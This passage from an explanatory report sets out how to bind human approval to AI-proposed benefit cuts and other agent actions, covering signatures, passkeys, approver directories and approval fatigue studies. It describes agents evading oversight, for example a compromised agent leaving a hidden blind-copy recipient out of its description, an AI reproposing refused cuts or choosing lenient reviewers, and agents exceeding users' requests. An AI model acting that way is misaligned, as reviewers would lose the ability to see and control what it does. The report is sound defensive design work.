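| Carried out | The payment system has lowered the payment | Nothing |
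| Denied | A caseworker has signed a refusal | Nothing |
| Expired | Time ran out first | Nothing |

A partly approved cut has no more force than an unsigned one. Once a request is carried out, denied or expired, its status is final. If a denied request could become approved, whoever wanted the cut could take it from one caseworker to the next until somebody agreed. A payment could also be lowered twice on one signature if a carried-out request could go back to approved. A caseworker who regrets a refusal has to wait for a new request based on the facts at that time.

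*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft for the OpenID Foundation, also uses one-way states, but "approved" is a final state. The program requesting access must then query the policy decision point again and include the approval as an additional fact. The original refusal stands until that second check succeeds.

Neither sequence gives the reviewer much opportunity to reverse an approval. In Schrock's diagram, an approved request can only take effect or expire, and McGuinness allows cancellation only while a request is pending. A caseworker who notices ten minutes later that she approved the wrong claimant needs to be able to withdraw the approval. The agency should add a final state called "withdrawn" and have the payment system check for it before paying.

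A refusal is final for only one request, so the AI system could propose the same cut every night until a tired caseworker gives in. Zabolotnii gives each proposed action a limited number of retries after a failure, and the agency could limit repeat proposals in the same way. After one refusal, for example, it could require new evidence before the gate accepts another request for the same cut.

### One benefit stop, step by step

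On Monday 7 December the AI system proposes to stop a claimant's housing supplement. She receives £140 a week, of which the supplement is £40. The gate writes the proposal in a fixed form:

```
{
  "action": "changeAward",
  "award": "20417",
  "effectiveFrom": "2026-12-11",
  "newWeeklyPence": 10000,
  "oldWeeklyPence": 14000,
  "recordVersion": 61
}
```

The form has to be fixed because a hash depends on every character. Two programs that put these fields in different orders would get different hashes for the same cut. Schrock uses a public standard that sorts the fields and removes the spacing (the line breaks above are only for readability). Programs must also reject a form that contains the same field twice. Otherwise a form could give the new payment as both 10000 and 1000, and the caseworker's screen might show the first while the payment system used the second.

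Say the hash of this form begins with 7c1e (the hashes here are invented). The gate puts it into a second form, the clearance, and the caseworker signs that at 10:40:

```
{
  "decisionHash": "7c1e...",
  "executor": "payments",
  "expiresAt": "2026-12-07T11:40:00Z",
  "oneTimeNumber": "e05b...",
  "reviewer": "caseworker-118",
  "ruleHash": "b2d0..."
}
```

The rule needs a hash as well as a name, because the agency could change its text and keep the name. The one-time number is random and at least 128 bits long, so nobody can guess it and two clearances will not share one by chance. Naming the executor prevents anyone from using the clearance at a different system. (How the agency knows that the key and the screen were really the caseworker's is a separate problem.)

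When the cut arrives, the payment system makes six checks:

1. It writes the change it is about to make in the fixed form, hashes it, and compares the result with 7c1e.
2. It checks the caseworker's signature on the clearance.
3. It compares b2d0 with the hash of the rule now in force.
4. It checks that 11:40 has not passed.
5. It checks that the claimant's record is still at version 61.
6. It checks that nobody has used the number e05b, marks it as used, and lowers the payment.

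The cut does not go ahead if a check fails or if the payment system cannot run the check, for example because the store of rules is offline.

Suppose a faulty program drops a zero from the new payment after the caseworker has signed. The payment is now 1000 pence, so the claimant would get £10 a week instead of £100. The payment system hashes the altered form and gets 4fa9, which does not match the 7c1e in the clearance. It rejects the cut, even though the signature is genuine, the rule is current and the hour has not run out. Writing 4fa9 into the clearance would not get the cut through, because the caseworker's signature would no longer be valid. If the agency had recorded her approval only as a tick beside award 20417, the £10 payment would have gone through.

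The first check works only if the payment system hashes the command it will run. If it hashed an attached copy of the proposal and then ran a separate command, that command could be wrong even though the copy was correct.

The one-time number guards against the same clearance being used twice. The gate might send an approved £40 deduction twice after a network fault, and both copies would have the right hash and a valid signature. A record version would reveal the second copy, but many old systems don't keep record versions. Schrock reports a formal model in which each clearance works only once. When the modellers removed that condition, the checker found a sequence of steps in which the same receipt authorised an action twice.

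Marking the number as used and lowering the payment must succeed or fail together. A database can guarantee this if it holds both records. If the steps are separate, a crash between them can leave the clearance marked as used with the payment unchanged, or the payment lowered with the clearance still valid. The agency can't join the two steps when an outside bank carries out the payment change. If the bank doesn't reply, the agency has to find out whether the first instruction went through before it sends another. The main and standby payment systems must also share one list of used numbers. Otherwise, the standby system would accept a clearance that the main system had already used, and the reuse wouldn't be visible in the receipt.

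### How long a clearance lasts

In Schrock's example, the approver must decide and the system must act within 15 minutes of the request. McGuinness sets separate time limits for the request and the approval. In one example, the request stays open for nearly three hours, and the approval lasts four hours from when it is given.

Separate time limits for the request and the clearance suit the agency better than a single limit. A caseworker may need three days to reach a case, but once she has signed, the payment system can apply the cut in seconds. The request could stay open for a week and the clearance for an hour. If the payment system accepts changes only in a nightly batch, the clearance has to last until the batch runs, which is a reason to send approved cuts individually.

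A clearance that expires quickly protects against facts that no software can look up. The claimant may have posted proof that she still qualifies, and the letter may be unopened in the agency's post room, where the payment system's checks won't find it. A shorter gap between the caseworker's signature and the cut leaves less time for such a letter to arrive.

### When the facts or the model change

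A matching hash shows that nobody altered the cut. The hash still matches if the claimant's circumstances have changed and the cut is based on an outdated record, so the payment system looks up the current record version instead of relying on the one in the form.

Zabolotnii sets the strictest requirement, tying each approval to specific versions of the context, the rule, the input, the output and the component that produced the output. If any of these changes before the action, the approval is void. Every mandatory check runs again after approval, even if nothing has changed. Schrock's clearance covers the action and the rule, and the system that receives it must also apply its current policy. McGuinness likewise requires the policy decision point to make a new decision using current rules and facts. Errico's AARM specification requires approvers to have the full context, but its approval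 requirement does not address changes to that context after they answer.

These differences matter when the agency updates its model. Suppose 70 approved cuts are waiting for the nightly batch when engineers install a new version. Under Zabolotnii's rule, all 70 go back to the caseworkers. Under Schrock's, they go ahead unless the agency put the model's version into the form or its policy checks the version. A caseworker has judged each cut on its merits, which is a reason to let them through. But she may have relied on the old model's summary of the file, and the engineers may have replaced that model because its summaries were wrong. Voiding the approvals is safer, and it adds little work if clearances last an hour, because few cuts will be waiting at any moment.

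The agency can also tie a clearance to too much. If the form included a hash of the claimant's whole file, a note that she had phoned to ask about opening hours would void the clearance. McGuinness recommends leaving out details that always change, such as timestamps. A new document from the claimant should still void the clearance. The agency will misjudge some kinds of changes at first. It is better to start with too many that void the clearance, since the result is a second look by a caseworker.

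Zabolotnii tested the version checks on 18 invented sequences of events, and the full policy gave the expected result in all of them. A variant that still accepted checks and approvals after the context or rule had changed got 13 right. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected results, so the test doesn't measure how often approvals go stale in practice.

Code-hosting services can already cancel a reviewer's approval if a programmer later changes the code. In a second test, on 72 attempted actions in a simulated code-review process, Zabolotnii's contract and a separately written program with the same features both matched every label given by two AI judges. An agency whose workflow software can cancel outdated approvals may not need a new framework.

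### Clearing several cuts at once

With 160 cuts to clear on an ordinary day, caseworkers will ask to approve them in groups. Errico lists batch approval of similar actions as a direction for research but doesn't specify how it should work.

The gate should not accept a standing approval for cuts, such as "all housing supplement stops this week", but it can accept a list of 20 exact cuts. It can hash each cut and put the 20 hashes into one form, which the caseworker signs once after marking each cut as approved or denied. If someone later alters the ninth cut, its new hash won't be on the list, so the payment system will refuse that cut without affecting the other 19.

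Each cut still needs its own one-time number, because the first cut would use up a shared number and leave the rest without clearance. Each also needs its own result. McGuinness's draft gives a bundle with mixed answers the status "partial" and forbids programs from inferring the answer for one item from the bundle's status. In a careless design, a bundle in which the caseworker approved 17 cuts and denied three could be marked "completed", and the payment system might carry out all 20.

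To discourage approval without reading, the agency should keep any batches small and leave every box empty to begin with.

### Separation of duties and several approvers

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. Schrock's rule requires this and also that all the approvers be different from one another.

At the agency, the initiator is normally the AI system, so a check that only compares the initiator with the approver rarely excludes anyone. A caseworker could ask the AI to reassess a claimant she dislikes and then approve the cut it proposes. The agency therefore has to exclude anyone who started the reassessment or edited the evidence from approving the decision. Code-hosting services have a similar option that prevents the last person to change the code from approving it.

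For the most serious cuts, such as stopping someone's entire income, the agency might require approval from two of a group of five caseworkers. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) is a companion draft on such rules. A separate proposal, *counter-sign* (2026), also collects signatures from several people, using keys that the coordinating service does not hold.

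Collecting two signatures creates problems that collecting one doesn't. Suppose one caseworker signs on Monday, but the request expires before a second caseworker signs. On Thursday the AI proposes the identical cut, and a different caseworker signs. Someone could combine the two signatures, although the caseworkers never approved the same request. Schrock prevents this by putting the same random number in every approver's form, with a new number for each request. The agency's system must issue that number, not the program presenting the signatures. The agency's rule must also determine who may approve. If the AI could choose its two reviewers out of five, it could learn which ones never refuse and pick them.

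Every approver should also get the same information. Schrock warns that a malicious coordinating service could show each approver a different reason for the request and still collect valid signatures. The draft requires the stated reason, if there is one, to be identical in every form, but older checking software doesn't enforce this.

If each of two caseworkers misses one wrong cut in ten, and they work independently, both will miss one in a hundred. If the second signs because the first has signed, the figure stays near one in ten. The agency can help keep the reviews independent by hiding the first answer until the second is in.

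Two signatures do not prevent two people from conspiring. Schrock concedes that the rule also fails if one person has enrolled under two identities or an approver is coerced. The signed records make such cases easier to investigate and therefore riskier for the people involved. The formal proofs do not address these failures, because the model that links approval to execution covers exactly two approvers and assumes nothing about whether they are honest with each other.

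### When nobody answers

A lack of response must never count as approval. Zabolotnii makes this a fixed principle, so the system defers or stops an action if a required review misses its deadline or no qualified reviewer is available. Under Errico's specification, a gate that defers an action because the context is unclear must refuse it by default when time runs out, and must not let it through. The specification only recommends refusal on timeout when the action is waiting for a person's approval. The same requirement does block the action until a decision arrives, but anyone buying a gate advertised as AARM-compliant should check how the timeout is set.

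If the caseworker doesn't respond, the agency can refuse the cut, which ends the request. It can also keep holding the request, so that the old payment continues and a caseworker can still approve the cut, or escalate it to someone else. Refusing and holding have the same effect on the claimant, because she is paid as before. But if the agency holds a request indefinitely, a caseworker may approve it weeks later based on the facts from the day it was made. A sensible schedule would give the caseworker two working days to respond, then give a team leader another three, and then let the request lapse.

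Cover for absent staff also needs limits. In Schrock's draft, a stand-in has only the powers that the absent person both held and delegated, and the draft recommends that a chain of delegation have no more than two links. The project's reference software does not yet check this.

Errico requires any action that needs the result of a held action to wait with it, while unrelated actions should proceed. The letter telling the claimant that her supplement has stopped must therefore wait, but her change of address can go through. Errico also caps how many actions one session may have deferred at a time, and the gate refuses any beyond the cap. Refusing cuts does no harm to the people facing them, but the same cap on new awards would turn away people who have no income.

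Keeping the old state has a price even for cuts. If 3,000 justified cuts averaging £40 a week are waiting, the agency overpays £120,000 a week. If it later reclaims the money, the claimants have run up a debt because of the agency's delay. For other decisions the price of waiting can be much higher:

| Held decision | What happens while it waits | Response to silence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a benefit | The claimant is paid, perhaps too much | Escalate, then let the cut lapse |
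| Delete a database | The data stays where it is | Refuse |
| Refuse medical treatment | The patient goes untreated | Find another clinician before the deadline, or approve the treatment |
| Freeze a payment to a suspected thief | The money may be gone within hours | Escalate at once to someone on duty |

The medical case shows why "refuse when in doubt" is ambiguous. If review times out, an insurer's gate should block the denial, after which the insurer can approve the treatment without a clinician. Refusing the treatment instead would break California's SB 1120, which leaves such refusals to clinicians. Zabolotnii acknowledges that a gate which blocks whenever a check fails can do harm through delayed care, denied service or unequal access to scarce reviewers, and calls for service limits and a named owner of the fallback. Whoever writes a clearance rule therefore has to consider what happens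 to the affected person if no one clears the decision.

### Emergency overrides

On a Friday evening the AI system detects that someone has used one computer to change the bank details on 30 awards. It proposes to freeze the payments due at midnight. The clearance rule applies because a freeze stops a payment, but the caseworkers have gone home. If the gate keeps the old state, the payments will go out and a thief may collect the money. But if the AI could freeze payments by itself, a false alarm would leave 30 households without rent money for the weekend.

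The agency needs an override for such nights, and it should write one before they come. The safest kind changes who may approve, or how many people must, and still requires a person to approve each exact decision. A duty officer could sign alone where the normal rule asks for two caseworkers. The override should meet four conditions:

- **A named user.** The duty officer signs with a personal key. A shared emergency password would leave 20 possible users and no way to tell which of them froze the payments.
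- **A short life.** The permission covers these 30 payments for one hour. The freeze itself ends at noon on Monday unless a caseworker clears it.
- **Immediate notice.** The system alerts the owner of the clearance rule and someone outside the duty officer's chain of command as soon as the officer signs. It tells the claimants too, through contact details older than the suspicious change.
- **Later review.** Within two working days, a person who took no part decides whether the emergency was real and can release the payments or compensate the claimants.

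The AI system may report the suspicious changes, but it must not be able to invoke the override or choose the duty officer. Urgency is also a common pretext. Errico gives the example of a message claiming that the chief executive urgently needs a production database dropped, an action that the gate blocks whatever the context. The agency should likewise list decisions for which the override is never available, such as deleting all its payment records.

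An operator also can't use an override to avoid a legal requirement. If the law requires two people to confirm a biometric match at a stadium, the operator can't let one person do it because the queue is long.

In Schrock's sequence, nothing executes without approval. The agency can fit the override into the sequence by writing a separate emergency rule with its own hash. Every receipt then shows which rule the officer used, so anyone with the records can count the overrides.

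The gate itself may also fail. If the override depends on it, staff will look for the old administrator's password. The agency can keep a sealed emergency credential that two people must open together, change it after each use, and compare every payment before and after. A team that needs the override twice a year is probably using it for emergencies. If that rises to 40 times a month, the ordinary route is too slow, and the agency should add reviewers or narrow the rule before the override becomes the usual way to stop a payment.

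## Establishing that the right person gave the clearance

The payment system accepts a cut only with the caseworker's signature, but many approval systems require no signature and record only that somebody clicked "approve" in an application.

When a caseworker logs in each morning, the server gives her browser a token, and the browser sends it back with every request. The server treats any request with that token as hers. A recorded click at 10:40 therefore shows only that something with her token sent a request. The request could have come from the caseworker, a colleague at her unlocked computer or a program that had copied the token.

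AI agents make this problem worse. Suppose the agency gives its caseworkers an assistant that reads their email and operates their browser. If a caseworker tells it to "sort out my queue before lunch", it can click "approve" 30 times in her session, and the server will record 30 approvals by her. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, acknowledges that today's login methods were designed for people acting directly. It has set up a working group that will, among other things, try to distinguish actions a user starts from those an agent starts.

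Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if somebody who controlled the agent could not produce that approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that follows. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. But Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software platforms for running agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify.

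Asking twice doesn't help if both answers come through the same channel. Kodathala and colleagues describe a security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. A code sent to the caseworker's phone is only a little better, because she types it into the browser, where the assistant can read it, and the code isn't tied to a particular cut.

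### Signing with a security key or phone

The agency can instead use *passkeys*, which many websites already offer in place of passwords. A passkey is a key pair whose secret key stays in an *authenticator*, such as a USB security key, a phone or a chip in a laptop. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the web standard for using them. To clear the £40 housing supplement cut, the process would be:

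1. **Enrolment.** On her first day, the caseworker registers a security key. It creates a new pair of keys for the agency's website, keeps the secret one and sends the agency the public one. It can also send a signed statement of what kind of device it is.
2. **Challenge.** The server sends the authenticator a value to sign. For an ordinary login this is a random number. For a clearance, Schrock requires it to be the hash of the form that the approver is signing, which at the agency already contains the decision's hash, 7c1e.
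3. **Check of the person.** She touches the fingerprint reader or enters a PIN. The authenticator does the check itself, so the agency never receives her fingerprint.
4. **Signature.** The authenticator signs the challenge, the website's address and a flag recording that the check succeeded. The browser fills in the address, so a signature that she gave on a fake copy of the site would have the wrong one.
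5. **Verification.** The payment system checks the signature with her public key. It also hashes the clearance form, compares the result with the challenge, and confirms the address and the flag.

The flag is easy to overlook. W3C's sample code requests the fingerprint or PIN check only "if possible", which is also the standard's default. Under that setting, a touch may be enough, so anyone who found the security key in her laptop could approve cuts. Schrock requires the check for approvals. The agency should too, and its payment system should reject any signature without the flag.

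An assistant on the caseworker's computer can request a signature, but it cannot touch the fingerprint reader. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, gives this need for a human gesture as a reason autonomous agents can't use passkeys. The agency wants clearances to require that gesture. For routine actions, Ganesan proposes giving agents separate keys held in secure hardware. The system would send a summary of any high-risk action to the person's own device, and her signature would cover only that action. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, but the agency can already give its assistant a separate account and refuse to accept that account as a reviewer.

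This protection works only if the agent cannot operate the authenticator. The W3C standard allows an authenticator to be software on a general-purpose computer, and an agent that controls the computer may be able to use it. The standard also covers passkeys that synchronise across a user's devices. Synchronising helps a user who loses a phone, but anyone who breaks into the account that synchronises the passkeys may get a copy.

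W3C describes an employer that mails each employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately. This keeps the passkey on one device. But whoever prepared the package may have had both the key and the PIN, and could have signed with them. It is safer to create the passkey in the caseworker's presence and let her choose the PIN.

### Device keys, software keys and operator-held keys

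The caseworker's signature is strong evidence against the agency only if the agency could not have made it. Schrock divides signing keys into three classes by who holds them:

| Where the secret key is | What the operator can forge | How somebody else could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| In a security key or phone | No signature from that key | Take the device and learn the PIN |
| In software on her computer | Any signature, if its technicians can copy the key | Run a program that copies or uses the key |
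| On the operator's server, which signs after she logs in | Any clearance in any caseworker's name | Take over her session or the server |

Schrock assumes that the operator cannot access the software keys, which is reasonable if the operator is an outside company that only runs the approval service. But the benefits agency owns its caseworkers' laptops, and its technicians can probably install programs and read files on them. A software key may therefore offer hardly more protection against the agency's own management than a key stored on the agency's server.

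Operator-held keys are mostly found in older systems. Schrock says their receipts must be labelled, and that anyone relying on those receipts should treat them as the operator's word that the person approved. These keys still offer some protection against an AI agent that has no access to the server or to the caseworker's session. As evidence, codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness. The app calculates each code from a secret the server also stores, so the server could have produced the code itself.

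Even with device keys, Schrock claims only that the operator cannot forge an approver's signature. The operator might still obtain an approval that no genuine reviewer intended, by adding a false reviewer to the list or showing a real reviewer false information on screen.

### Who controls the list of reviewers

A signature identifies who gave the clearance only if the payment system can link the public key to a particular reviewer. The system therefore needs a list, which Schrock calls the *approver directory*, of each reviewer's identifier, role and public key, along with the key's type and the dates between which it is valid.

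Whoever controls this list can add a false reviewer. Suppose a manager wants to clear the 3,000 held cuts over a weekend. She buys a security key, registers it under the name of caseworker 118, who is on holiday, and signs all the clearances. Every signature is mathematically valid, even though the real caseworker's key stays at home. Schrock describes this as "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

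The remedy is to require a second party to sign each new directory entry. Under Schrock's draft, an organisation that uses an outside approval service should keep the key that signs the directory. If the service runs the directory instead, either an administrator at the organisation or a group of existing approvers must sign every enrolment, and the receipt must include their signature. A directory signed only by the service gives no better evidence than operator-held keys, however secure the caseworkers' own devices are. The draft requires verifying software to treat the two as equally weak, but Schrock's reference software does not do so yet.

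For the benefits agency, the second party has to be someone its managers cannot instruct. An administrator within the agency would catch a mistake by the software supplier but might not refuse the chief executive. If the finance ministry runs the payment system, it could sign each enrolment after checking the person's identity and job. The payment system would then reject the manager's 3,000 clearances, because the ministry had never signed the entry for her new key. Existing caseworkers could sign for new colleagues instead, although someone still has to vouch for the first few.

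Neither signature proves that "caseworker 118" is a particular human being. Schrock leaves this to whoever enrols people, so somebody has to check the caseworker's passport and watch her register the key. As an inexpensive safeguard, the agency can also notify each caseworker whenever a key is added or replaced under her name, using an address the agency's managers can't change.

Replacing a key needs the same care as enrolling the first one. A caseworker who leaves her key on a train will want a new one that morning, and an impostor may ring the help desk with the same story. If every caseworker registers two keys at the start, one who loses a key can work with the spare while the agency cancels the lost key and checks her request. The agency cancels a key by adding an end date to its entry and keeping the entry, because an auditor will need it to check clearances she signed before the loss.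 The payment system must also use the current list of keys, or it will keep accepting the lost one.

### When the screen and the signature differ

A typical security key signs the challenge it receives but has no screen, so the caseworker has to rely on the web page to show her what the challenge represents. If the page displays a £4 deduction but the challenge is the hash of a form that stops her claimant's whole income, her signature will be genuine and will authorise the larger cut. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol, because cryptography cannot prove that the screen showed her what she was signing.

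The simplest way to get a false approval screen is to let the agent describe its own action. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves it out of its description. The researchers showed that description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the email. All 15 refused when they were shown a card that listed both recipients, which separate, trusted software had generated from the actual command.

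With the trusted card, these models caught 98% of all the attacks tried on them, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. No people took part, so the tests didn't measure how many false descriptions a caseworker would catch, but they did show that even an attentive approver can't object to something that isn't on the screen.

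Schrock requires three remedies, the second and third only for higher-stakes decisions:

- **Draw the display from the signed data.** The software that shows the cut must read the same bytes that it hashes, never a separate description. The AI's explanation can appear beside them, as plain text of at most 280 characters, marked as an unverified claim.
- **Register the template.** A template determines which fields appear and how. If the rule's hash also covers the template, nobody can change the layout without changing the hash in the clearance.
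- **Use a second, independent display.** Another organisation's system sends the main facts to the caseworker's phone, and she compares them with her screen before signing.

A display drawn from the right data can still mislead by leaving something out. If the template shows the new payment but not its start date, a cut from next Friday looks the same as one backdated by six months. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require that different actions always produce different cards. At the agency, each card should show at least the claimant, the old and new payments, and the start date. A long card is harder to read, so identifiers that mean nothing to a caseworker can go at the bottom.

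For the third remedy, the payment system could send a message such as "Award 20417: £140 to £100 a week from 11 December". If the finance ministry runs that system, the agency would have to deceive the caseworker on two displays, only one of which it controls. If the agency runs both, the message still protects her against a faulty or hacked laptop, but not against the agency.

In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, using a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. According to their analysis, however, that confirmation is no longer independent if an attacker controls the computer, and it leaves no signature that others can check. An agency that has to convince outsiders that the right person gave the clearance therefore still has a reason to use a second device.

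The receipt contains the action the caseworker signed, so it can prove that the payment system carried out a different one. But it contains no picture of her screen, so Schrock goes too far in saying that it makes any difference between what was displayed and what was carried out provable afterwards. With a registered template, an investigator can reconstruct what the screen should have shown, but can't prove that it did show this. To catch false screens in use, Schrock also recommends drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display deliberately differs from the request.

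### Payment codes tied to the amount and the payee

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years, because criminals can alter a payment after the customer approves it. European technical standards from 2018 require *dynamic linking* for remote payments. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be linked to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

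The agency's payment system makes the same kind of check when it compares a cut with the hash in the clearance, except that the hash covers every field of the cut.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, consider dynamic linking and similar payment checks to be the closest precedent for approving an agent's individual operations. They point out that these checks assume the customer deals directly with a trusted app. An AI agent between the customer and the bank breaks that assumption, because it may choose the payee and write the explanation she reads. In their design, the agent proposes an operation, the authoriser signs a hash of the operation, and a separate custodian uses the password or key needed to carry it out.

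The authoriser in that design is usually a person but may be another agent, so an operator that adopted the design for a clearance rule would have to add a requirement that a human sign.

### Signed mandates for agents that shop

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Its central document is the *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version published in 2026, a purchase with the customer present works roughly like this:

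1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final contents and price.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no AI model may run, shows the purchase to the customer.
3. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credential each check their mandate before going ahead.

The benefits agency could use an equivalent of the merchant's signature in the first step. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, the shopping platform must verify that signature before it shows the purchase to the customer. The agency's payment system could calculate and sign the old and new payment amounts, and the caseworker's screen could display a cut only if it had that signature. The caseworker would then see figures from the system that will make the change.

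AP2 has a second mode for customers who are not present. The customer signs a mandate with conditions, such as buying a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100, and the agent later signs the actual purchase with its own key. This isn't clearance, because no person approves the particular purchase. The merchant receives a mandate for a specific purchase in both modes, so it has to check who signed it. If the conditions don't make clear whether a purchase is allowed, the merchant can return an error that brings the customer back to approve it.

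Even when a customer is present and approves a mandate, it may not be signed with her own key. AP2's *Flow Examples* includes a *trusted agent provider* model, in which the company that provides the shopping agent signs with its own key after the customer approves. This is the payment version of an operator-held key. The signature may be enough for a merchant that trusts the company, but it is weak evidence of the customer's approval in a dispute between her and the company.

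Mastercard and Google developed a second scheme, Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that it links the customer to a cryptographic key, often through her device. It also records the limits she set and shows each party only the information it needs. This last feature would suit a benefits agency too, since a bank checking a clearance does not need to read the claimant's medical history.

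These schemes are not finished standards yet. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, and the alliance said that its working groups had started. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still describes version 0.2 and says that standardisation will continue at the alliance. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in October EMVCo was still developing a way for the parties to a payment to find out what a consumer had authorised. An agency that needs a gate now can borrow the design of these schemes, but it should expect the formats to change.

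### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular form after a successful fingerprint or PIN check. A supervisor who borrowed the caseworker's key and PIN could still sign as her. Requiring a fingerprint makes the key harder to lend, but the agency must also prevent anyone from registering a second person's finger on the device.

The signature also does not prove that she paid attention to the file or understood it. It is equally valid if she signs without reading the file, or reads it for ten minutes but misunderstands the rule on housing costs.

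It also doesn't show that she was free to refuse. A manager may have told her that her contract depends on clearing 60 cuts by Friday. No form of key custody can prevent that, but the agency can at least let caseworkers report pressure to someone outside their chain of command.

Stronger signatures also make it easier to blame the caseworker. If a false screen led her to stop the wrong person's income, the receipt will show that she signed for a cut she never saw. An investigator should therefore check the template, the software on her computer and any message from the second display before treating the signature as proof that she meant to approve that cut.

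## Making the review more than a click

A caseworker could clear all of a day's cuts with her own key, on an accurate screen, without reading one file, and every receipt would still be valid.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had been signing refusals in batches. A program called PxDx picked out claims where the treatment did not match an approved list of diagnoses, and over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 of them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it ran only after patients had received their treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their legal claims but let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director.

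Michigan's unemployment agency made most of its fraud findings without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system compared employers' records with claimants', treated many mismatches as fraud, and demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed 62,784 of these findings. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much human involvement helped. Even so, staff had played some part in nearly 10,000 of the wrong findings. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, and in January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement.

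### One dangerous command and 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic had a commercial reason to measure how much reviewers miss. It wanted to replace most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with *auto mode*, in which a second AI model checks each command and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

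The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode let through, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked the remaining 110. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers blocked nearly 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so they were of little use as a backstop.

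Anthropic's data from ordinary use also show that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that the same people push back when a request is rarer and easier to read.

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. An AI model graded the sessions, and the comparison was not randomised, so people who used auto mode may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

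The experiment is also limited because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and all the commands came from coding. Anthropic was assessing its own product, a week before making it the default for many customers. It does not say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

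People did better in a shorter test, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The group that approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the unwanted actions than the group with rules, and the automatic reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the group with rules. Individual approval's lead of five or six points over the automatic reviewer is small enough to be chance. Eighteen prompts are also probably too few to tire anyone out.

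### Fatigue and missing information

Security researchers call the decline in attention *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply, some of which is used up by each request. A gate that requires approval 500 times a day may be less safe than one that requires it five times, because the reviewer is already clicking "approve" by habit when the dangerous request arrives. The paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the idea.

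Tired users also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

Better information helps reviewers even when they are no more alert. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Many of these requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it earlier filled with data the user said not to share.

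| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
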